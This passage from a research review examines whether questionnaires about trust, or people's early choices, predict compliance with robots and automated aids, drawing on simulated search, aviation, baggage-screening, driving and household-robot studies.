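Pooled studies rarely separate trust reported before use from trust reported later. Gurney and colleagues could do so because they had data from three experiments in which people completed a trust questionnaire before working with a simulated robot. They compared two predictors of later compliance, the questionnaire and whether a person followed the robot's first recommendation. That first choice helped predict compliance in all three experiments. The questionnaire didn't help in two, and in the third, people with higher trust scores complied less.

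### The task and the three experiments

Participants searched a series of buildings in an online simulation. Some held gunmen or dangerous chemicals. The robot entered each building first, checked it with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and reported whether it was safe. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear always protected the participant, but using it took some time. Anyone who met a threat without it lost far more time.

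Gurney and colleagues counted any choice that matched the robot's advice as compliance. Their score therefore includes both putting the gear on after a warning and leaving it off after an all-clear, though the second is reliance in the narrow sense.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 198 online workers | 53 military cadets | 148 online workers |
| Buildings | 24, in 3 missions | 120, in 8 missions | 45, in 1 mission |
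| Robot | Same one throughout | A new one each mission | Same one throughout |
| Automation reliability | 100% or 80% | 80% | 89% |
| What varied | Reliability, explanations | Appearance, explanations, admitting mistakes | Explanations |

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) first reported Study 1. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for making decisions with incomplete information.) Four of the robot's eight versions never made a mistake. The other four had a faulty camera and sometimes called a building safe when a gunman was inside. The versions also differed in whether the robot gave no explanation, described what two or three of its sensors had detected, or stated how confident it was.

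Participants found out whether the robot had been right as soon as they entered a building, even if they had ignored its advice. Sceptical people could therefore learn about the robot as quickly as trusting ones, so the study is a poor test of whether Lee and See's feedback loop magnifies small early differences in trust.

Study 2 is from *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018). Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, worked with eight robots in turn, and the experimenters introduced each one as new. Every robot was wrong about 3 of its 15 buildings. Some looked like dogs, some stated their confidence, and some admitted their mistakes and promised to learn from them.

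In Study 3, everyone visited the same 45 buildings in the same order, and the robot made the same five mistakes, the first at the sixth building. The robot either gave no explanation, explained its decisions, or explained both its decisions and what it had learned from its mistakes.

### A questionnaire about people

The questionnaire was the Disposition to Trust inventory. Its 12 statements form four groups of three. The first group is about benevolence, or whether people care about each other. The second is about integrity and includes "In general, most folks keep their promises." The third is about competence and includes "Most professionals are very knowledgeable in their chosen field." The last is about the respondent's own trusting stance, such as whether they give new acquaintances the benefit of the doubt. Researchers average each respondent's ratings into one score.

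The inventory measures propensity to trust people, not opinions about this robot. None of its 12 statements mentions a machine, so someone could agree with all of them and still doubt that a robot's camera works.

The inventory comes from research on online shopping, which helps explain this. In *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce*, McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar (2002) made it one part of a larger model that also covers trust in the web's safeguards, beliefs about a particular shop, and the intention to deal with that shop. Researchers who borrow only the disposition items leave out the parts of the model closest to behaviour.

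### How the test works

Compliance in these experiments also depended on which version of the robot a person worked with. Gurney and colleagues therefore began with a regression, an equation that predicts each person's later compliance from the robot version alone. They then added the inventory score, the first choice, or both:

Model 1: later compliance = a + b × robot version + error

Model 2: later compliance = a + b × robot version + c × inventory score + error

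Model 3: later compliance = a + b × robot version + d × first choice + error

Model 4: later compliance = a + b × robot version + c × inventory score + d × first choice + error

The first choice is 1 if the person followed the robot's first recommendation and 0 if not. Later compliance leaves out that first building, so the first choice doesn't count in both measures.

Model 1 is "nested" in the others, which means that it is the same equation with one or two terms missing. Adding a term almost always reduces the error a little, even if the term is random noise. An F-test shows whether the reduction is larger than noise would usually produce. For one added term:

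F = reduction in squared error ÷ squared error left per degree of freedom

In Study 1, adding the first choice reduced the total squared error by 0.242. The remaining error was about 0.022 per degree of freedom (the number of people minus the number of quantities estimated). Dividing the first figure by the second gives an F of about 11 (11.032 before rounding). A useless term would produce an F at least that large about once in 1,000 tries (p = 0.001). Adding the inventory reduced the squared error by only 0.019, giving an F of 0.832, which a useless term would match or exceed 36% of the time (p = 0.363).

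### What predicted later compliance

The table shows the results for all three studies. The correlations are partial, meaning they control for differences between robot versions, and were calculated from the regression results that Gurney and colleagues published.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inventory, one point higher** | | | |
| Difference in later compliance (percentage points) | +0.7 | +0.4 | -5.2 |
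| p | 0.363 | 0.739 | 0.003 |
| Partial correlation | 0.07 | 0.05 | -0.24 |
| **First choice, followed rather than refused** | | | |
| Difference in later compliance (percentage points) | +8.6 | +4.3 | +11.5 |
| p | 0.001 | 0.017 | below 0.001 |
| Partial correlation | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Averaged across the three studies, with more weight for the larger ones, the partial correlation with compliance is about -0.05 for the inventory and 0.27 for the first choice. The first choice is clearly the better predictor, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in compliance among people who worked with the same version of the robot.

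Study 1 gives the most precise estimate for the inventory. For each additional point of trust, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 percentage points less compliance to 2.3 points more, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The robot version alone accounted for 42% of the variance in later compliance, far more than either measure of the person. Adding the first choice raised this to 45%.

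Gurney and colleagues also used compliance during the whole first mission to predict compliance in the other two. This explained 51% of the variance, up from 45%, and the inventory again added nothing.

**Study 2** is harder to interpret. The first choice helped predict compliance, but the model containing it explained only 16% of the variance, or 9% after a correction for the number of terms. Compliance during the first mission did not predict compliance in the other seven (p = 0.82). This is odd, because the first mission includes the first choice and 14 others, and 15 choices should be more informative than one. With only 49 of the 53 cadets in these regressions, the first-choice result could be a fluke, or habits formed with one robot may not have carried over to the next.

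The cadets' compliance also varied little, which left little for any measure to predict. Once the first robot's version is taken into account, their compliance rates typically differed from the average by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 in Study 1 and 19 in Study 3. The rates may have been similar because each was averaged over more than 100 buildings and all the cadets worked with the same eight robots. The time limit may also have made the cadets more alike. They had 10 minutes to search 15 buildings, and the gear took 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off, so doing both for every building would have taken the full 10 minutes.

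The inventory predicted compliance only in Study 3, where higher scores predicted lower compliance. A person who scored one point higher ignored about two more of the remaining 44 recommendations. Adding the inventory to a model that already included the first choice improved the prediction, so the two seem to measure different things.

In Study 3, the choice people made in the building after the robot's first mistake predicted their later compliance as well as the average of all seven choices up to that point. Both had a partial correlation of 0.44 with later compliance. People who followed the robot in that building complied 19 points more in the remaining 38 buildings than people who didn't.

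### Why might trusting people have complied less?

A lower compliance score can reflect good judgement. The robot in Study 3 made five mistakes, and a person who spotted two of them and ignored the advice both times would score lower than someone who followed all of it. Singh and colleagues found that people who generally trusted automation caught more of its failures. If the same was true in Study 3, the negative link between trust and compliance would reflect better judgement by trusting people.

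Gurney and colleagues don't report whether the trusting participants' extra refusals came when the robot was wrong, but another of their papers makes this explanation less likely. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), which uses the data from Studies 1 and 3, reports that participants in Study 3 chose correctly in about 29 of the 45 buildings on average. Following the robot every time would have given 40 correct choices. At most five of the roughly 16 wrong choices can have come from following bad advice, so the average participant must have rejected at least 10 good recommendations. Most refusals were therefore mistakes, although the trusting participants' extra refusals could have been exceptions.

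Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the contrast between studies. The estimates from Studies 1 and 3 differ by almost 6 percentage points for each point on the inventory, and a gap that large would arise by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 comparisons. A difference in the robots, the participants or the length of the task probably changed the relationship.

This limits the inventory's practical value. Gurney and colleagues point out that a negative predictor can still be useful if it is reliable. But the designer of a new robot could not tell whether high scorers would comply less, as in Study 3, or about as much as everyone else, as in Study 1.

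### Did the inventory predict the first choice?

McKnight and colleagues expected disposition to matter early, before a person has much experience to go on, so a weak link with compliance over a whole session would not contradict that expectation. Gurney and colleagues therefore tested whether the inventory predicted the first choice. It did not significantly predict the first choice or the first five choices in any of the three studies.

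One yes-or-no decision per person contains little information, so the estimates are too imprecise to support the researchers' claim of strong evidence that disposition and early compliance are unrelated. In Study 2, people who scored one point higher could plausibly have been anywhere from 18 percentage points less likely to 18 points more likely to follow the first recommendation. In Study 3, the range is from about 11 points less likely to 8 points more likely. Only Study 1 gives a much narrower range, from about 2 points less likely to 7 points more likely, which still allows a modest positive link.

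### Does the first choice measure trust?

Gurney and colleagues suggest that early behaviour may reflect a person's predisposition to trust more accurately than the inventory does, provided that trust and compliance are related as researchers usually assume. But a first choice can predict later choices without reflecting trust.

Suppose Erin wears the gear in every building because she is cautious. The robot calls 25 of the 45 buildings safe, including the first, and warns her about the other 20. She refuses its first recommendation. In the remaining 44 buildings, her choices match its advice only when it warns her, so her compliance rate is 20 out of 44, or 45%. Her first choice correctly predicted a low rate, but caution caused both, and she may have no doubts about the robot.

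Misunderstanding the instructions or being in a hurry could produce the same kind of consistency. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* reports that in Study 3 the fullest explanations increased compliance, apparently because more people followed the advice to leave the gear off. A score that combines both kinds of advice can't show whether a person's low compliance comes from ignoring warnings or ignoring all-clears. This distinction matters because the pooled evidence suggests trust is more closely related to reliance than to compliance.

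Study 2 shows even more clearly why compliance should not be treated as trust. When the robots gave no explanation, Wang and colleagues found that cadets followed 89% of the recommendations but rated their trust in the robot's ability at only 2.99 out of 7. When the robots stated their confidence, compliance fell to 79% and trust rose to 5.07. The cadets also made the correct decision 85% of the time instead of 69%. Because they could see when a robot was unsure and ignore it then, they complied less often with the robots they trusted more. The cadets gave these trust ratings after each mission, and the comparison is between types of robot, so it is only weak evidence of which cadets would comply most.

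Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that past behaviour reflects many influences, and that it predicts future behaviour best over a short period, in similar situations and when the person changes little. These conditions held in Studies 1 and 3, which each took place in a single session.

The cause may not matter if the robot only has to predict what people will do, but it does if the robot will give fuller explanations to people who are likely to refuse. Those explanations could help a person who doubts the robot's sensors, but would probably do less for Erin, who would wear the gear anyway.

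Some of the behavioural measures also have an advantage because they were taken later. Participants completed the inventory before seeing any of the robot's results, but when they reached the building after its first mistake, they had seen it succeed five times and fail once. A short trust questionnaire given at that point would allow a fairer comparison. The first choice is closer to a fair comparison with the inventory because participants made it before any feedback, although they had already heard the robot's recommendation and any explanation it gave.

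### Would a questionnaire about machines do better?

The inventory may have failed partly because its questions were about the wrong thing. Answers to a questionnaire about automation do seem more closely related to what people expect of an AI system. Biswas and colleagues found a link between people's propensity to trust automation and the accuracy they expected of an assistant, and it weakened only slightly after controlling for knowledge of AI and enjoyment of effortful thinking. But people may not follow an assistant they expect to be accurate, so this result doesn't show that such a questionnaire would have predicted compliance in the robot experiments.

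Data from Studies 1 and 2 may be enough to answer this question without recruiting new participants. Before their first mission, participants also completed questionnaires about negative attitudes towards robots and about complacency, the tendency to rely on automation without checking it. Neither the original papers nor the reanalysis reports whether these scores predicted compliance.

Gurney and colleagues limit their firmest conclusion to the inventory they tested, and recommend that researchers check any borrowed questionnaire against the behaviour they want to predict. They also suggest that differences in early behaviour generally predict compliance better than differences in self-reported trust, but three datasets with one questionnaire aren't enough to establish that.

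### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

All three datasets come from the same research group and use versions of the same simulation. Two related papers, *Measuring and Predicting Human Trust in Recommendations from an AI Teammate* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2022) and *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, use the Study 3 data, so they can't count as replications.

The second of these does add evidence that ratings given after a task partly reflect how well the task went. The robot's mistakes followed a script, so differences in people's scores came from their own decisions. Even so, people who chose correctly more often later rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity. In Study 1, each additional correct choice out of 24 was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale, after allowing for how often the person had followed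 the robot.

No other group seems to have run a direct replication. The closest parallel is *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Participants solved logic puzzles in which each answer was a medicine for a sick alien, and most received advice from a simulated AI. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of second-best or wrong recommendations a person agreed with, and split people into a high half and a low half.

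In both experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 and 316 participants, a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half. The strength of the link implies that roughly 7 in 10 people stayed in the same group, compared with 5 in 10 by chance. Participants' earlier answers to personality questions were not significant predictors. However, the researchers used only a few questions for each trait and warn that such rough measures could have missed a real link.

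This supports the finding that early behaviour tends to persist, using a different task and research group. It doesn't repeat the comparison with a trust questionnaire, because Swaroop and colleagues didn't use one. *Adjust for Trust* mentions their work in a passage about earlier studies in which propensity to trust failed to predict reliance on AI, but Swaroop and colleagues measured broad traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism.

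Their first experiment also shows that early behaviour can be a poor guide to later behaviour. Participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without a countdown timer. Overreliance in the first shift predicted overreliance in the other three if the first shift had a timer, but not if it had none (p = 0.64), apparently because people changed how they worked once they had been under time pressure. A follow-up paper, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), adds that people seem to learn different ways of using AI depending on the kind of help they received earlier. A person's first few choices may therefore partly reflect how the system presented its advice, not just a stable trait.

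## What do studies in aviation, driving, security screening and robot emergencies find?

The three datasets that Gurney and colleagues analysed all come from one simulated search with a robot, so a trust questionnaire might predict compliance better in other settings. Other researchers have recorded both trust and behaviour with cockpit automation, self-driving cars, baggage scanners and household robots. Some asked about trust before use and some only afterwards. A few changed what people knew or saw beforehand to test whether their behaviour would change too.

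### Army aviators

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators, who had flown almost 2,200 hours on average. Each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications at the same time.

Aviators could switch on automation for each of the four tasks from a control panel whenever they liked, which Ranes and colleagues counted as delegation. If performance on a task dropped too low, a prompt appeared on the screen, and switching the automation on in response counted as compliance. The researchers use "reliance" more broadly than usual, to mean the total time the automation was on.

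Before training on the simulator, the aviators answered six questions about their propensity to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in a 12-item checklist about their trust in the automation. The study therefore has early and late ratings from the same people, unlike Patton's pooled correlations.

Neither rating predicted what the aviators did:

| | Compliance | Delegation | Total time on |
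|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity, before the trials | p = 0.716 | p = 0.738 | p above 0.48 |
| Trust, after each trial | p = 0.386 | p = 0.990 | p above 0.48 |

Ranes and colleagues don't report the size or direction of these links, so with only 17 people a modest link either way remains possible.

Propensity did predict later trust. Aviators who scored one point higher on the propensity questionnaire scored an average of 1.38 points higher on the checklist (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 2.74, p = 0.047), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. The interval comes close to including zero, so the evidence for this link is weak too.

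Lee and See's chain from beliefs to behaviour seems to break late. General trust in automation carried over, at least somewhat, into trust in this particular system, but trust in the system didn't predict its use. Asking about the particular system, or asking later, would therefore not have improved the prediction. The aviators' trust also varied enough for a link with use to show. Even after allowing for propensity to trust, their checklist totals typically differed from the average by about 10 points on a scale from 12 to 84.

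The compliance measure may be part of the problem. Prompts appeared only when performance fell, so aviators who did well would have had few chances to comply. Ranes and colleagues also rechecked their compliance analysis with a method they used only for outcomes that varied little, which suggests that the aviators mostly responded to prompts in the same way.

Delegation varied plenty, but it depended on the task. Each task gave the 17 aviators 68 opportunities to delegate, one per trial:

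| Task | Trials in which aviators delegated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 | 87% |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 of 68 | 37% |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 | 35% |

Someone who always predicted that the aviator would delegate would have been right in 58% of these cases. Someone who predicted delegation only for the resources and tracking tasks would have been right in 72%, without knowing anything about the aviator. Compliance didn't differ significantly between tasks, but it was more common when aviators reported a higher workload.

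The automation also stayed on longer when aviators had switched it on unprompted. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people stick with automation they have chosen. But the difference could simply be due to timing, because an aviator can switch it on at the very start of a trial, while a prompt comes only after something has gone wrong, when less of the trial remains.

### When even reliability makes no difference

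Ranes and colleagues made the automation 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, and the aviators used it about equally at both levels. A more reliable system is supposed to earn more trust and therefore more use. The study found no link between the aviators' questionnaire answers about trust and their use of the automation, but it had little chance of finding one if even a 20-point difference in reliability didn't affect use.

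The researchers suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough to reduce their workload. The aviators may also have failed to notice the difference between the versions, which lay in how quickly and accurately the automation responded. Each trial lasted only five minutes, and they had three other tasks to attend to. The task score also rose by about one point for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was on, so an aviator with doubts about it could still sensibly have switched it on.

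A larger difference in reliability would make a better test. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for such a test but reports no results. About 100 Americans would sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with help from a robot called Otto, which would catch 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces sent to it, depending on the round. Players could change Otto's share of the work at any time.

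The plan has two features that the aviator study lacked. Before the game, players would answer separate questionnaires about trust in people, trust in machines, and what they expect of Otto after reading a short description of it. If only the Otto questions predicted behaviour, that would suggest that the other questionnaires fail because they are too general. The game would also adjust its speed until each player, working alone, could sort 80% of the pieces, so that differences in skill wouldn't be mistaken for differences in trust. But the experiment would measure delegation, and Otto gives no advice, so it could not show whether trusting people follow more recommendations.

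### Baggage screening

The most encouraging result for questionnaires comes from a task much like Anna's. In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008), Merritt and Ilgen had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and decide whether to use an automated aid. The students answered the same six trust questions at different times. Their early and late answers related differently to other measures, and Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the answers reflected both a general disposition to trust and trust based on experience with the aid.

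They also concluded that knowing a student's extraversion and propensity to trust machines could improve predictions of whether the student would use the aid. The study had 15 times as many people as the aviator study, so its result deserves more weight than that study's single null result from 17 people. The machine's characteristics also mattered and interacted with the student's, so the result doesn't establish a general rule that trusting people use automation more. It also concerns whether students decided to use the aid, which is different from whether they followed its alarms.

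In the airport-screening experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, trust and compliance correlated at 0.56 (p = 0.03, about 31% shared variance) among the 15 students who worked with the aid, but at -0.06 among 12 certified screeners. Trust was not linked to reliance in either group. The positive result among students can easily mislead readers who overlook when trust was measured.

But participants rated their trust only after the task, so the 0.56, like Pharmer and colleagues' correlations, can't show whether trust beforehand would have predicted compliance.

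Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the students based their decisions on the aid, while the screeners decided for themselves and used it as confirmation. That would explain why trust mattered only among the students. But with groups this small, a gap this large would arise about 12% of the time even if the groups didn't really differ, so the data don't firmly establish a difference. The screeners' figure also leaves out three people who had switched the aid off throughout. If those three trusted it least, leaving them out would have hidden part of any link.

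### Driving

*Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulator study in which 80 German and Chinese drivers used a highly automated car. The car occasionally issued a take-over request, a signal that the driver must take back control. Drivers rated their trust before and after the drive, and these ratings were "not connected to behavioral measures". This supports the general pattern, but the paper's summary of the result doesn't separate the early ratings from the late ones, so it doesn't show what the early ratings alone could predict.

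In the 2016 driving study by Hergeth and colleagues that Patton included, more trusting people monitored the automation less (a correlation of -0.25). But this estimate comes from only 35 people, so it is too imprecise to rule out a correlation of zero.

Driving also complicates the idea that more trust means more compliance. Anna depends on her aid when she follows its alarm, but a driver who follows a take-over request stops depending on the car. A driver who trusts the car completely may be reading a message when the request comes, and so respond later than a suspicious driver whose hands are already near the wheel. Trust could then go with slower compliance, even though the trusting driver fully intends to obey. In a study that combined responses to take-over requests with time spent looking away from the road, opposite effects of trust could easily cancel out.

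### A robot and a kitchen fire

Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, asked people to imagine living with a robot called Jace. They recruited 200 online workers, mostly from the United States and India, and analysed the 154 who paid enough attention to the story. Before the story began, participants completed the same 12-item Disposition to Trust inventory that Gurney and colleagues tested.

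Participants then clicked through an illustrated story in which Jace performed ten household tasks. For one group it did everything correctly. For the other four it made three mistakes at the beginning and three at the end. Some mistakes were trivial, such as picking the wrong jigsaw piece, and others were serious, such as charging a phone in the toaster or leaving the hamster outside in the cold. Finally a fire broke out in the kitchen, and Jace asked to be trusted with it. Participants could leave the fire to Jace, fight it alone, fight it with Jace, or leave the house with the robot and call the fire brigade.

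People who believed more strongly that others are benevolent were more likely to trust Jace with the fire (p = 0.014). The inventory's other three parts, on integrity, competence and a generally trusting stance, did not predict the choice. The published figures fit a comparison of two groups, presumably people who left the fire to Jace and everyone else. If so, the correlation between belief in benevolence and the choice is about 0.20, or 4% shared variance.

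This is a genuine positive result from trust measured beforehand, and there are several reasons to treat it cautiously:

- Four tests give chance four opportunities. If none of the four parts had any link with the choice, at least one would still reach a p of 0.014 or lower up to about 5% of the time.
- The part that worked is an odd one. Whether a robot can put out a fire is a matter of competence, yet faith in other people's competence predicted nothing.
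- Disposition had no link with how reliable participants found Jace, or with their faith in its abilities. If trusting people left the fire to Jace because they trusted it more, their ratings of it should have been higher too.
- The option for leaving the fire to Jace began with the words "I trust Jace". Choosing it is partly an answer to another trust question, and nobody risked getting burned.

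People who thought others were more benevolent also found the story more realistic, so they may have differed in how they approached the exercise, not only in how much they trusted the robot. The personality traits agreeableness and conscientiousness were also related to the choice. Experience with robots was not, but three-quarters of the participants had none.

Jace's earlier performance had a more visible effect. Participants tended to let Jace handle the fire after it had completed ten tasks flawlessly, and to refuse after two rounds of serious mistakes. When Rossi and colleagues asked people why they had not trusted Jace, many cited its errors.

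In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues report a follow-up with a real robot. Six people each visited a Care-O-bot 4 in a house at the University of Hertfordshire six times over three weeks. The robot offered them biscuits, played films and helped with puzzles. It made serious errors on the first day for three of them and on the last day for the other three. In one error, it told a visitor something the participant had told it in private. At the end, an alarm sounded, a red light came on and the robot announced a fire in the garage.

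This was more convincing than a storyboard, and one frightened participant rushed for the front door. Of the three people who had seen the errors on the last day, two chose to leave the fire to the robot and one chose to work with it. None of the three who had seen the errors on the first day chose to involve the robot. *Evaluating People's Perceptions of Trust in a Robot* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2020), which appears to describe the same experiment, concluded that first impressions shape trust. But even a perfect split between two groups of three would occur by chance 1 time in 10, so no result could have been statistically significant.

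The disposition to trust other people had no significant link with the choice either. Only six people took part and each made one choice, so this is no evidence against a link. The participants filled in questionnaires on the first and last days, and the published account doesn't make clear on which day they answered the disposition questions.

Rossi and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Robinette and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people to an exit. Every participant followed the robot, even though it had already behaved erratically, so differences in trust could not predict who would comply. Some participants in that experiment and a similar one said they had assumed the emergency was staged, or that following the robot was part of what they had agreed to do.

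The table lists the studies that compared trust with behaviour, including those that asked about it only afterwards.

| Study | People | Trust measure and timing | Behaviour | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranes and colleagues | 17 aviators | Propensity before; checklist after each trial | Switching automation on | None found for either |
| Merritt and Ilgen | 255 students | Propensity, plus six questions asked early and late | Using a screening aid | Propensity helped predict use |
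| Chavaillaz and colleagues | 15 students, 12 screeners | Checklist after the task | Following alarms | 0.56 for students, -0.06 for screeners |
| Hergeth and colleagues | 80 drivers | Ratings before and after | Behaviour in a simulator | None found |
| Rossi and colleagues, storyboard | 154 online workers | Disposition before | Trusting a robot with a fire | One of four parts, about 0.20 |
| Rossi and colleagues, real robot | 6 visitors | Disposition, first or last day | Trusting a robot with a fire | None found |

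### Changing trust before use

None of the links in the table shows that trust causes behaviour. People who score high on a trust questionnaire may also be less cautious, less skilled or keener to please the experimenter, and any of these could affect what they do. To test whether trust is the cause, researchers have to change people's trust, for example by randomly assigning participants to different introductions to the same system.

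Suppose an airport tells half its trainee screeners that colleagues elsewhere speak highly of the new aid, and tells the other half that colleagues have complained about it. The first group's trust averages 5 out of 7 and the second group's 4. The first group then follows 76% of alarms and the second 70%. If the introductions affect compliance only through trust, then:

effect of trust = difference in compliance ÷ difference in trust = 6 points ÷ 1 point

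Each additional point of trust would raise compliance by 6 percentage points, provided the introduction affects compliance only through trust. That condition is hard to meet. Trainees who have heard complaints may look harder at every bag and so find more reasons to overrule the aid, even if they trust it as much as other trainees do. The introduction would still have caused the difference in compliance, but the formula would overstate how much of it was due to trust.

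In *Introduction matters* (2018), Körber, Baseler and Bengler had 40 people take a simulated 17-minute motorway drive in a car that could drive itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Before the drive, some received information meant to raise their trust and others received information meant to lower it. The two groups then reported moderately different levels of trust.

The group with the favourable introduction looked less at the road and the instruments, and more at a task unrelated to driving. When drivers had to take over to avoid a collision, that group took 1.15 seconds longer on average. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 38 metres in that time. Six people in that group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did.

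This is much stronger evidence of an effect than the correlations provide, and it fits Lee and See's model well. People who heard good things about the car depended on it more, and some depended on it too much. But the evidence doesn't show that they would have followed more of the car's advice, and their slower take-overs illustrate how trust can delay the response a system needs. The evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because information that lowers trust in a car can also teach drivers what to watch for.

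The way an aid is introduced can have a clear effect on its use even when a questionnaire predicts use poorly. The introduction shifts everyone in a group in the same direction, and the personal differences that weaken a correlation largely cancel out when researchers compare group averages. An employer could therefore influence how trainees use an aid by introducing it differently, but still be unable to tell from their questionnaires which of them will follow it most.

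First impressions can also affect compliance with a robot's request. Rossi and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students who had no experience with it to let it into a secure dormitory. Students were more likely to agree if the robot appeared to be delivering food than if it had no obvious purpose, and more likely to agree when they were in a group. The apparent delivery may have given them a reason to open the door rather than made them trust the robot more.

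Giving people more knowledge of a robot has had mixed effects. *A matter of consequences* summarises two school studies, in which secondary pupils became familiar with a robot called Pepper and primary pupils with one called Kaspar. Greater familiarity led the older pupils to trust Pepper with critical situations and mental tasks, but had no significant effect with Kaspar. The two groups differed in age, size and time spent with the robot, any of which could explain the contrast. These results also cover only what pupils believed the robots could handle. A test of whether trust changes behaviour would also have to measure what the pupils did.

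In *How Social Robots Influence People's Trust in Critical Situations*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2020) compared a robot that gave social cues with one that did not, in three situations of increasing seriousness. People trusted the two robots equally when the stakes were low or moderate. In the most serious situation, the social cues made people less willing to trust the robot.

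## What happens to initial trust once people use the system?

In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, what drivers heard about an automated car still affected their behaviour during a 17-minute drive. But people often use a system for months or years and gather their own evidence about it. How long their initial trust lasts depends partly on how much evidence they get.

### How experience dilutes initial trust

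Take an invented example. Frank and Grace start work as baggage screeners with the same aid. Frank expects 60% of its alarms to be correct, and Grace expects 90%. Each holds this view about as firmly as if it came from ten past alarms, so Frank starts with 6 correct alarms out of 10 in mind and Grace with 9. The aid is actually right 80% of the time. Both see 40 alarms, find out the truth about every one, and add the 32 correct ones to their starting counts:

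Frank: (6 + 32) ÷ (10 + 40) = 76%

Grace: (9 + 32) ÷ (10 + 40) = 82%

A gap of 30 points has shrunk to 6. Ten alarms are enough to halve it, and 90 would leave only 3 points.

Now suppose that Grace and Frank follow alarms only while they expect more than 70% of them to be correct. Grace complies from the start. Frank's expectation passes 70% soon after the tenth alarm, and he complies from then on. Over the whole session Grace follows all 40 alarms and Frank about 30, so their initial trust correctly predicts who complies more. Both follow all of the last 20 alarms, so by then their compliance is the same despite their different initial trust.

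Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model on this principle, but let successes and failures count for different amounts:

trust = (a + s × successes) ÷ (a + b + s × successes + f × failures)

Here a and b describe the person's initial trust, and s and f are the weights of a success and a failure. As the person sees more cases, a and b matter less, and trust settles at a level that depends only on the system's reliability and the two weights. Someone who weighs successes and failures equally ends up trusting an 80% reliable aid at 80%. With the weights that Guo and Yang use in one illustration (20 for a success, 50 for a failure), trust settles at about 62%. Experienced users can therefore still differ a lot in trust, but the differences come from how they weigh failures rather than from their initial trust.

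Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. However, four of the 39 people almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did, so any distrust they began with did not fade with use. Guo and Yang call such people "disbelievers" and suggest that propensity to trust may be part of the reason, though they did not test this.

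Dilution also takes time, so it can't explain why the inventory that Gurney and colleagues tested didn't predict even people's first choice, which they made before seeing any results.

### When people learn only by complying

Frank and Grace's estimates converged because both learned whether each alarm was correct. If they could learn this only by searching the bag, Frank would never learn it, because he expects 60%, which is below his cut-off, and so never searches a flagged bag. After 40 alarms he would still expect 60%, while Grace, who searches every flagged bag, would have reached 82%.

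Under these conditions, using the aid corrects only trust that is too high. If Grace overestimates the aid, she keeps searching and discovers her mistake. But if the first three alarms were false, her estimate would fall to 9 ÷ 13, or 69%, and she would stop searching, so she would not discover that the aid is usually right.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning found something similar about trust in people, in an experiment published in Psychological Science. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. On the whole, they underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Participants who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted.

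Some robot studies have the same feature. In the table-clearing task in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), the robot could pick up an object successfully or fail, or the person could step in. A person who stepped in to take a wine glass didn't find out whether the robot would have dropped it.

Most experiments on compliance are closer to the first example, because participants learn the correct answer after every case, whatever they did. Strickland (2024) similarly describes models in which people learn a system's reliability by observing whether the automation was correct each time.

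These experiments therefore leave little room for small early differences in trust to grow the way they can in Lee and See's loop. A weak link between initial trust and compliance in these experiments doesn't show that initial trust is unimportant at work, where people may never learn whether the advice they ignored was right. But it may still be unimportant there for many people. A colleague whose estimate starts at 75% would search the flagged bags, as Grace does, and their estimates would converge. Initial trust has a lasting effect only if some people start with enough of it to comply and others don't.

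Researchers could test this directly by measuring trust first, then randomly assigning people to see either every outcome or only the outcomes of the advice they followed.

### What researchers found when they tracked trust

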